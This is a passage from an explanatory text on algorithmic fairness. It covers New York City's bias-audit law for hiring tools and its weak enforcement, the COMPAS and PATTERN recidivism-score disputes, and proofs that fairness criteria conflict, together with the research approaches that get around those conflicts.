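The law sets no pass mark. DCWP told employers that the law does not require "any specific actions" in response to a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also does not require error rates or evidence of validity, so auditors do not have to check whether the people a tool favoured performed well in the job. In a disparate impact claim, the audit would help a plaintiff with the first step, proving a gap, but would not show whether the employer could justify it.

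The ratios also depend on the quality of the data. Auditors must normally use records of the tool's actual use, but they may pool records from many employers. An employer that has used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed data. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. DCWP chose not to define "statistically significant" and set no standards for test data. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

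Gerchick and colleagues read all the audits they could find. One auditor had used this freedom to generate applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough made-up applicants, random scores give impact ratios close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Only 16% of the reports used test data. In the others, pooling data across employers often left readers unable to tell how much came from the employer whose website they were on.

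Missing information on race and sex is a more common problem. DCWP does not let auditors infer these traits, and in 83% of the audits some applicants had not given them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ further applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

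$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

DCWP's résumé example has 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Across the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the worst assumption, which is extreme because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for audits that vendors and employers cite as evidence of fairness. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though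 it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

### How many employers published an audit

To test what a job applicant could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of 511, mostly firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with large providers of internships and employers already known to have published an audit. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

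The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The list included employers already known to have published audits, which probably raised the number of audits found. The number of notices is probably too low, because employers may send them by post or email and the students did not apply for any jobs. The sample was built around Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about employers of warehouse or restaurant staff.

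These figures don't give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the firms knows how many of the 391 used a tool the law covers. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have decided its software falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law, and researchers cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year on a wider search and found 44 reports published by early November 2024, which contained 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An audit expires after a year, but they found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

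Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. These findings don't necessarily conflict. A full audit contains more than 20 ratios, so a few low ones can affect many audits, and the second study also covered another year of reports. All the low ratios in the second study involved race, alone or combined with sex.

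### The city's enforcement

DCWP mainly waited for complaints. Its head at the time explained in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the task. She told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue an "education-first approach".

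In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% were misrouted and never reached DCWP, the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, especially because applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score.

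DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers posted the results. The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. All 32 companies, they note, came from published lists of employers that had posted an audit, so the review could not have caught an employer that had posted nothing.

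In its reply, DCWP denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, check that audits were up to date and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without them, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

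The city became more aggressive toward technology companies in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave DCWP more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale listed algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief, a newspaper for city workers, reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) that Levine planned to rely on existing laws. A bill introduced in May by Julie Won, a council member, would create an office inside DCWP to handle complaints about AI in hiring, housing and credit. Supporters said it would address gaps in enforcing Local Law 144, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms*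 (2026). The office would still depend on complaints from applicants, who mostly cannot see violations.

### Why so few, and whether disclosure helps

Of the explanations for the low numbers, employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them has the most direct evidence. Of the 26 firms that answered the emails from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, and 26 firms is a small, self-selected group. But one employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered, which suggests that even cautious firms saw room for argument. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an interview with SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, and blamed this discretion for the low numbers.

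Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described clients that had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Fear of lawsuits may explain this. A low ratio on a public website is useful evidence for a plaintiff, and the law gives employers no protection in return for publishing it. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the law would cost at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate, and a federal discrimination suit can cost far more. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell study began and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. The US government has since withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement, which reduces the risk, but applicants can still sue.

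This fear cannot be the whole explanation, since about half the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found included a ratio below 0.8. Weak enforcement makes the other two problems worse, because without inspections an employer that publishes nothing runs little risk. An inspector who asked how a firm weighted its scores could challenge a doubtful claim to be exempt, and regular fines would make it riskier to hide an audit.

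There is little sign that applicants can use the audits to decide where to apply, which the law's supporters expected them to do. The Cornell students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often found nothing, and none of the reports explained the results well enough to guide an applicant. Disclosure is easier to justify by its effects on employers and researchers. Wright and colleagues argue that the law's most likely benefit is to make employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and the missing data only because the audits were public. They want future laws to require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and the regulator to publish all audits in one place. Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by their purpose, so that an employer could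 not escape the law by changing how much weight it gives to a score.

One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants would be better off if it had replaced a biased tool with fair interviewers. But the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human reviewers, so there is no way to check.

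## The COMPAS crime-risk score

New York City's audits compare selection rates but not error rates, partly because employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Courts know more about outcomes because police record new arrests of released defendants. In 2016, journalists used such records to test a commercial risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which started the best-known dispute in fairness testing. The company that sold the score used the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

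### ProPublica's test

Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most people answer a 137-item questionnaire when they enter jail. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The software gives each defendant scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Race is not an input, but the model is a trade secret, so outsiders can't check how it weighs its inputs. Broward's courts mainly use COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, and courts elsewhere also use it in sentencing.

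The case against the score rests on *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and searched court and jail records up to April 2016 for new arrests. They counted a defendant as a reoffender if a new arrest followed within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They matched records by name and date of birth, and found errors in just under 4% of the 400 cases they checked.

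ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's user guide, supervision agencies were more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. For the main comparison, it also tried to exclude anyone with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
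|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score of 4 or less, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score of 4 or less, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

A false positive is a defendant who scored 5 or more and was not arrested again. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have such a score. The false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders with low scores, was much higher for white defendants. The relative gap in false positive rates grew when ProPublica raised the threshold, which some critics had thought too low. When only scores of 8 or more counted, the rate for Black defendants was about three times the rate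 for white defendants.

The reporters also ran a regression and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to score 5 or more than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records before and after the score. This evidence is weaker because the regression can't show that race itself made the difference. It left out other facts that the score may use.

### Northpointe's reply

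In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias and argued that its critics had examined the wrong errors. A judge who sees a score of 8 doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, and wants to know how often people with that score do. By ProPublica's own counts, 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the white defendants who scored 5 or more had no new arrest. Among those who scored lower, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. A given label therefore meant roughly the same thing for both groups, though COMPAS slightly understated the risk of Black defendants compared with white ones.

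The company also pointed to overall accuracy. If one defendant reoffends and another doesn't, a useful score should usually rank the first above the second. An earlier Northpointe study found that COMPAS did this 67% of the time for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants. ProPublica's figures were lower but almost identical for the two groups, at 62.3% and 62.5%.

### How both could be right

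The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of results are connected. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. Of these, $pN$ reoffend, and the score flags $pN(1-FNR)$ of them, where $FNR$ is the false negative rate. The other $(1-p)N$ do not reoffend, and the score flags $(1-p)N \times FPR$ of them, where $FPR$ is the false positive rate. If the positive predictive value is $PPV$, there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false positives for every true positive, so

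$$(1-p)N \times FPR = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times pN(1-FNR)$$

Dividing both sides by $(1-p)N$ gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's guess. The Broward figures give

$$\text{Black defendants: } 1.059 \times 0.588 \times 0.720 = 0.448$$

$$\text{White defendants: } 0.649 \times 0.691 \times 0.523 = 0.235$$

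The first factor depends only on the base rate and is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in both groups, the false positive rate would therefore have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. A score with equal positive predictive values could also have equal false positive rates, but only by missing many more Black reoffenders. If it identified 52% of white reoffenders, as COMPAS did, it could identify only 32% of Black ones.

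ProPublica was therefore right that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have been scored high-risk. Northpointe was also right that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Chouldechova checked other thresholds and found unequal error rates at all of them. Around the same time, other researchers proved that the conflict holds more generally. The identity doesn't settle which measure a court should care about. It also takes the base rates as given, and the Broward base rates had two problems.

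### Errors in the record

The first was a mistake in the data. To follow everyone for two years, the reporters should have left out anyone scored after 1 April 2014. They left out those with no new arrest but kept those who had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 people kept by this mistake, which gave the dataset 44% more reoffenders than it should have had. Without them, the overall base rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

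| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates can't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. The false negative rates hardly change, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction weakens Northpointe's defence more, since only about half of the people with scores of 5 or more were arrested again. The gap in positive predictive value also grows from four points to six, which is statistically significant ($z$ is about 2.7), although it still doesn't disadvantage Black defendants. Northpointe's analysts and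 many academics had used the same dataset without noticing the error, though it had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field.

The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that every figure in the dispute uses a new arrest as its label, and an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, some of the gap in base rates reflects policing. A 2013 study of another risk score, cited by ProPublica, raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts measured reoffending.

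Biased arrests would undermine Northpointe's argument too. Suppose 60% of flagged defendants in each group are arrested again, which satisfies predictive parity. Suppose also that the police arrest 90% of Black reoffenders and 75% of white ones, and never arrest an innocent person. Then 67% of flagged Black defendants have committed a new crime, compared with 80% of flagged white defendants. The score would overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, and a test based on arrests would not detect this. Nobody knows how large this effect was in Broward, because nobody has a record of the crimes that led to no arrest.

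### What equal rates would cost

A court that considers unequal error rates a problem could use different risk thresholds for different groups. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the Broward data to estimate how much would be lost by doing so. They assumed that detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime has a benefit of 1, and that detaining anyone has a cost of $c$, between 0 and 1. Detaining a defendant whose probability of committing a violent crime is $r$ therefore has an expected gain of $r - c$. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above $c$ and release everyone else, regardless of race.

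Equalizing detention rates or false positive rates across races generally requires a separate score threshold for each race. A court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. It would then release some Black defendants who are more dangerous than some of the white defendants it detains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalizing detention rates in Broward would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and that 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom a single threshold would release. Equalizing false positive rates requires a different pair of thresholds and also reduces public safety.

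These losses depend on a narrow definition of the benefits. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally bad and detention as equally harmful for everyone, and it ignores long-term effects, such as what repeated detention does to a neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge these limits and concede that a single threshold can produce stark racial disparities. They suggest that courts could offer released defendants more support or replace detention with supervision.

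### Error rates and the spread of risk

Their analysis also casts doubt on error rates as evidence of bias. A small change in the threshold affects only people whose risk is near it, but the false positive rate is an average over everyone in the group who would not reoffend, including those far from the threshold. The rate therefore depends on how risk is distributed across the group. Two groups can have different false positive rates under the same threshold even if their base rates are equal and the court knows everyone's exact risk.

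Suppose a court detains anyone with a risk above 50%. Each group has 100 people, of whom 40 would reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk members | 50 people at 20% | 80 people at 30% |
| Higher-risk members | 50 people at 60% | 20 people at 80% |
| Base rate | 40% | 40% |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 20 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 7% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 60% |

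Group A has a false positive rate five times as high, although the court holds both groups to the same standard. Now suppose the police arrest another 100 people from group A for minor offences, each with a 10% risk of reoffending, and the court releases them all. The number of group A defendants who would not reoffend rises from 60 to 150, so the false positive rate falls to 13%. By this measure the court has become much fairer to group A, even though it treated the original defendants the same way and the police arrested more people from the group.

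In ProPublica's charts of the Broward scores, white defendants cluster at the low end, while Black defendants are spread evenly from 1 to 10. A common threshold in the middle of the scale will flag a larger share of Black defendants, including a larger share of those who would not reoffend. This is a strong reason not to treat the gap in false positive rates, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, as proof that the score is biased. This reasoning holds only if the scores measure risk correctly. If arrests exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, a single threshold flags them at a lower real risk than white defendants.

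### The harm of a false positive

Critics of COMPAS can accept this explanation of the gap and still object to its effects. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble loses days or weeks in jail because of a wrong prediction, and Black defendants bear more of that loss. Chouldechova calculates how much more under a simple policy that gives a penalty of $t_{\max}$ to everyone with a high score and $t_{\min}$ to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is

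$$\Delta = (t_{\max} - t_{\min})(FPR_{\text{Black}} - FPR_{\text{white}})$$

If a score of 5 or more meant an extra 30 days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days there than white defendants who would not reoffend. Among defendants who would reoffend, the difference would be 5.9 days. The argument resembles that in *Griggs*, which also concerned a neutral rule with unequal effects.

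The effect of a COMPAS score depends on how judges use it. Barenstein thought it unclear how much they rely on the score when setting bail, but cited a study by Cowgill that found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between the low, medium and high risk categories. The labels therefore probably changed some decisions. Chouldechova limits her disparate impact argument to scores that lead to harsher treatment. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a false positive may benefit the person.

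The argument from the spread of risk and the argument from harm are compatible. The first shows that an unequal false positive rate is poor evidence that a score treats similar people differently. The second gives a reason to reduce the burden anyway. A court can do that without race-specific thresholds by making the consequences of a high score less severe.

### Testing the federal prison score

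The First Step Act of 2018 required the US government to assess every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending and to test the assessment tool each year. The tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), uses 15 factors, including age, criminal history and conduct in prison, to assign prisoners to four risk levels. Eligible prisoners at the two lower levels can earn 15 days of credit towards leaving prison early for every 30 days. Those at the two higher levels can earn 10, and must petition the warden before their credits count.

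The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) is the latest test. Researchers followed 40,293 people for three years after they left federal prison in the 12 months to September 2019. They counted any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody as reoffending. The results below are for men and treat the two higher risk levels as a prediction of reoffending.

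| | Base rate | Positive predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 72% | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 50% | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 66% | 23% | 39% |
| Native American | 72% | 83% | 41% | 25% |
| Asian | 28% | 67% | 12% | 37% |

PATTERN's gap in false positive rates between Black and white men is about as wide as the gap in Broward. PATTERN also fails the test that Northpointe relied on, and here the failure counts against Black men, because those at the higher risk levels reoffended less often than white men at the same levels.

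The reviewers gave most weight to a regression, similar to the one Cleary used for college grades in the 1960s, which showed that race still helped to predict reoffending once the score was known. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely, so PATTERN overstated their risk. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. The separate scale for violent crime understated Black men's risk, as they were 4.9 points more likely to have a new arrest for violence than white men with the same score. The overstatement of general risk had grown since earlier reviews for both Black men and Black women.

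The National Institute of Justice calls this its leading concern about the tool. The institute gives less weight to false positive rates, citing the conflict between fairness measures and the argument that these rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Official practice broadly follows Northpointe's view of what to test, and the government's tool fails that test.

Remedies so far have been modest. In 2022 the Justice Department moved the boundaries between PATTERN's risk levels, which narrowed the racial gaps in how people were classified but could not change each group's reoffending rate at a given score. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women because different factors predict their reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward did not use it. Among people rated high-risk there, 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended within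 two years. Separate scales by race would raise the problem of disparate treatment.

The Bureau of Prisons has also been working with the University of California, Berkeley, since 2023 to replace arrests with convictions as the label. That would exclude arrests that don't lead to convictions, but the label would still be affected by where the police look for crime. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found it too early to tell whether the bureau could collect the data. The report also listed the August 2024 review as the most recent. Everyone in that review left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the researchers had to calculate their scores afterwards from old records. The next review was due to cover the first prisoners whose scores could affect their release.

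## Why the criteria cannot all hold, and the ways around the proofs

Chouldechova's identity explains why a score like COMPAS cannot have equal error rates and equal positive predictive values when one group reoffends more often than another. The other criteria conflict in similar ways, and the proofs use only school algebra. In each proof, $p$ is a group's base rate. The two groups' base rates differ, as in the loan example, where 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay.

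### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Everyone a lender accepts is either a repayer or a defaulter. Repayers make up a share $p$ of the group, and the lender accepts a fraction $TPR$ of them. Defaulters make up the remaining $1-p$, and the lender accepts a fraction $FPR$ of them. The selection rate is therefore

$$TPR \times p + FPR \times (1-p) = FPR + p\,(TPR - FPR)$$

Under equalized odds, $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

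$$\text{selection gap} = (p_a - p_b)(TPR - FPR)$$

Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. Since the base rates differ, $TPR$ must equal $FPR$, so the lender accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an example of a bank that screens 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay a mortgage, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. The bank selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, which passes both tests but is no better than selecting applicants at random.

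A lender that keeps equalized odds and narrows the selection gap without closing it also loses accuracy. In the loan example, the rule that satisfied equalized odds had a selection gap of 10 points and made 25 mistakes per 100 applicants. To cut the gap to 4 points, the lender would have to shrink the difference between $TPR$ and $FPR$ from 50 points to 20, which would raise its mistakes to 40 per 100.

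### Demographic parity and predictive parity

Let $s$ be the selection rate, $v$ the share of accepted people who repay and $w$ the share of refused people who would have repaid. Every repayer is in one of these two sets, so

$$p = s\,v + (1-s)\,w$$

Demographic parity makes $s$ equal across groups, and predictive parity for both decisions makes $v$ and $w$ equal. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. Perfect prediction is not an exception, since it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

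The proof requires predictive parity among refused applicants as well as accepted ones. Suppose the lender accepts 40 of the 100 applicants in each group, and 30 of those 40 repay. Selection rates and positive predictive values are then equal across the groups. But of the 60 applicants refused in each group, 30 would have repaid in group A and 10 in group B.

### Calibration and equal average scores

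Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied the score itself. They required calibration within groups and two conditions that extend equal error rates to scores. The average score must be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not.

The proof starts by adding up a group's scores. If 50 people have a score of 30%, their scores add up to 15, and calibration means that 15 of them have the outcome. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of a group of $N$ people add up to $pN$, the number who have the outcome. Let $y$ be the average score of those people and $x$ the average score of everyone else. Then

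$$(1-p)N\,x + pN\,y = pN$$

and therefore

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

For group A this is $x = 1.5\,(1-y)$, and for group B it is $x = 0.67\,(1-y)$. If repayers score 70% on average in both groups, defaulters must average 45% in group A and 20% in group B. The two lines meet only at $y=1$ and $x=0$, so both groups can have the same averages only if the predictor is perfect, giving every repayer a score of 100% and every defaulter a score of zero.

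If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conflict disappears. A score that gives everyone the base rate then meets all three conditions, though it is useless for distinguishing between people. Like Chouldechova's identity, the theorem also applies to human estimates.

Ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that a score violates equalized odds and demographic parity more as it approaches the best possible score.

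The proofs require exact equality, apply every criterion to the same score or decision, and treat base rates as fixed. Researchers have found a way around each of these limits.

### Accepting small gaps

Few testers would object to true positive rates of 75% and 73%. In the next example, each group has 200 applicants, and the base rates are 50% and 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers accepted | 75 of 100 | 56 of 80 |
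| Defaulters accepted | 25 of 100 | 24 of 120 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 70% |

No rule short of perfection could make all three rows of percentages equal, but here every gap is only 5 points.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched a grid of possible rates for combinations like this one. They found 3,640 when they required exact equality and 199,314 when they allowed gaps of up to 10 points. With gaps of up to 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They report that base rate differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

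They also derived a formula for a related case, in which overall accuracy replaces positive predictive value. If the base rates differ by $\Delta$ and the tester allows gaps of up to $\gamma$, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can pass is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\Delta} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

for $\gamma$ up to half of $\Delta$. With $\Delta$ at 20 points and $\gamma$ at 5, the share is 75%. This sounds more generous than it is, because half of those pairs belong to rules that are no better than chance.

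Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets. They gave an optimiser everyone's outcome and used it to search for lists of people that met all the constraints, with 30% of each list required to be mistakes. For employment in New York, where base rates by race ran from 42% to 50%, it succeeded at every list length. For travel time to work, where they ran from 49% to 69%, it succeeded only for lists of 5% to 55% of the population. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 9% for urban pupils and 27% for rural ones, it never succeeded. The experiment shows that acceptable lists exist but not that a real model could find them, because a real model has to choose without the outcomes. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, offer a practical method that adjusts a finished model's output to come as close as possible to satisfying demographic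 parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. In their tests it improved all three with little loss of performance.

These results seem to clash with a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which says that meeting their conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. How much room "approximately" leaves becomes clear from a bound that Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved. Take a calibrated score, and suppose that the average scores of repayers differ between the groups by at most $d$, and likewise those of defaulters. The average distance between a person's score and their outcome (0 or 1) is then at most

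$$\frac{d}{|p_a - p_b|}$$

If $d$ is 5 points and the base rates differ by 40 points, the limit is 0.125, which only a very accurate score can meet. If the base rates differ by only 10 points, the limit is 0.5, which every calibrated score meets. The conflict is therefore mild when groups have similar base rates and becomes severe as the difference grows.

A fixed tolerance is also less strict when the rates are low. A 5-point limit would allow false positive rates of 10% in one group and 5% in the other, and the first group would have good reason to complain.

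### A calibrated score with equal errors in the decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues applied every condition to the score. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for the decisions based on it.

The loan rule that satisfied equalized odds shows how this works. Of the people that rule accepted, 82% repaid in group A and 67% in group B. Of those it refused, 33% in group A and 18% in group B would have repaid. If each person's score is the repayment rate for their group and decision, the scores are calibrated by construction. A lender who applies a single cut-off of 50% to everyone makes the same decisions as before, so the error rates are still equal across groups. Repayers' average scores still differ, at 70% in group A and 55% in group B, but neither calibration nor equal error rates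 requires them to match.

The method works only for some cut-offs. If the lender wanted at least a 70% chance of repayment, it would refuse everyone in group B, and the equality would no longer hold. In general, the people accepted in each group must repay at a rate at or above the cut-off, and the people refused must repay at a rate below it. The designer therefore has to know the cut-off, at least within a narrow range, and needs data good enough to separate repayers from defaulters in both groups. The designer must also use group membership to build the score and change some people's scores at random. A lender might have trouble defending either practice to an applicant, and the first raises the question of disparate treatment.

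Reich and Vijaykumar tested the method on the Broward scores and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used a US household survey with more than 1,800 variables to simulate a lender. They predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and compared people with and without education beyond secondary school. They assumed that a bad loan cost the lender ten times as much as a missed good one.

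| | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score with equal true positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Score without sensitive variables | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalizing the true positive rates raised the lender's loss by 3%. Leaving out sensitive variables, a common precaution, raised it by 14%, and creditworthy people in both groups got fewer loans. But the lender equalized the rates partly by lending to fewer creditworthy people with more education, and the false positive rates still differed, at 30% and 34%. Positive predictive values also stay unequal under full equalized odds, so Chouldechova's conflict remains.

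Another approach is to weaken calibration, but some weaker versions still conflict with equalized odds. Stewart and colleagues showed in 2024 that the conflict remains if each group's average score can differ from its base rate but must do so by the same amount in both groups. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024), Nielsen and Stewart found a condition, Spanning, that avoids the conflict and is satisfied by every calibrated score.

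### When people respond to the rule

Base rates can change if people know how an institution will judge them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model a choice such as whether to file an honest tax return. Each person has a cost $c$ of complying, and a favourable decision, such as no audit, is worth $r$ to them. Complying raises the chance of that decision from $FPR$ to $TPR$, so people comply when

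$$c \leq r\,(TPR - FPR)$$

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are below this limit. An institution can therefore equalize the error rates first and then adjust $r$ for each group until the base rates match, which makes the positive predictive values equal too.

In one of their examples, costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Suppose $TPR$ exceeds $FPR$ by 50 percentage points in both groups. If a favourable decision is worth 1 to everybody, 69% of group X and 31% of group Y comply. To raise group Y's compliance to 69%, the institution must make a favourable decision worth 3 to members of group Y.

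Penn and Patty acknowledge that two people who receive the same decision would face different fines or rewards because of their group. They compare this to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income, but a fine that varied by race would clearly be disparate treatment. They prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole range. Otherwise, equal stakes can work at some level, but that level may discourage people from complying.

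Their result also requires that people understand the rule before they act and want the favourable decision whether or not it is correct. The institution must also know how compliance costs are distributed in each group. Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past crimes, which nobody can change in response to a rule.

### Why no finite checklist is enough

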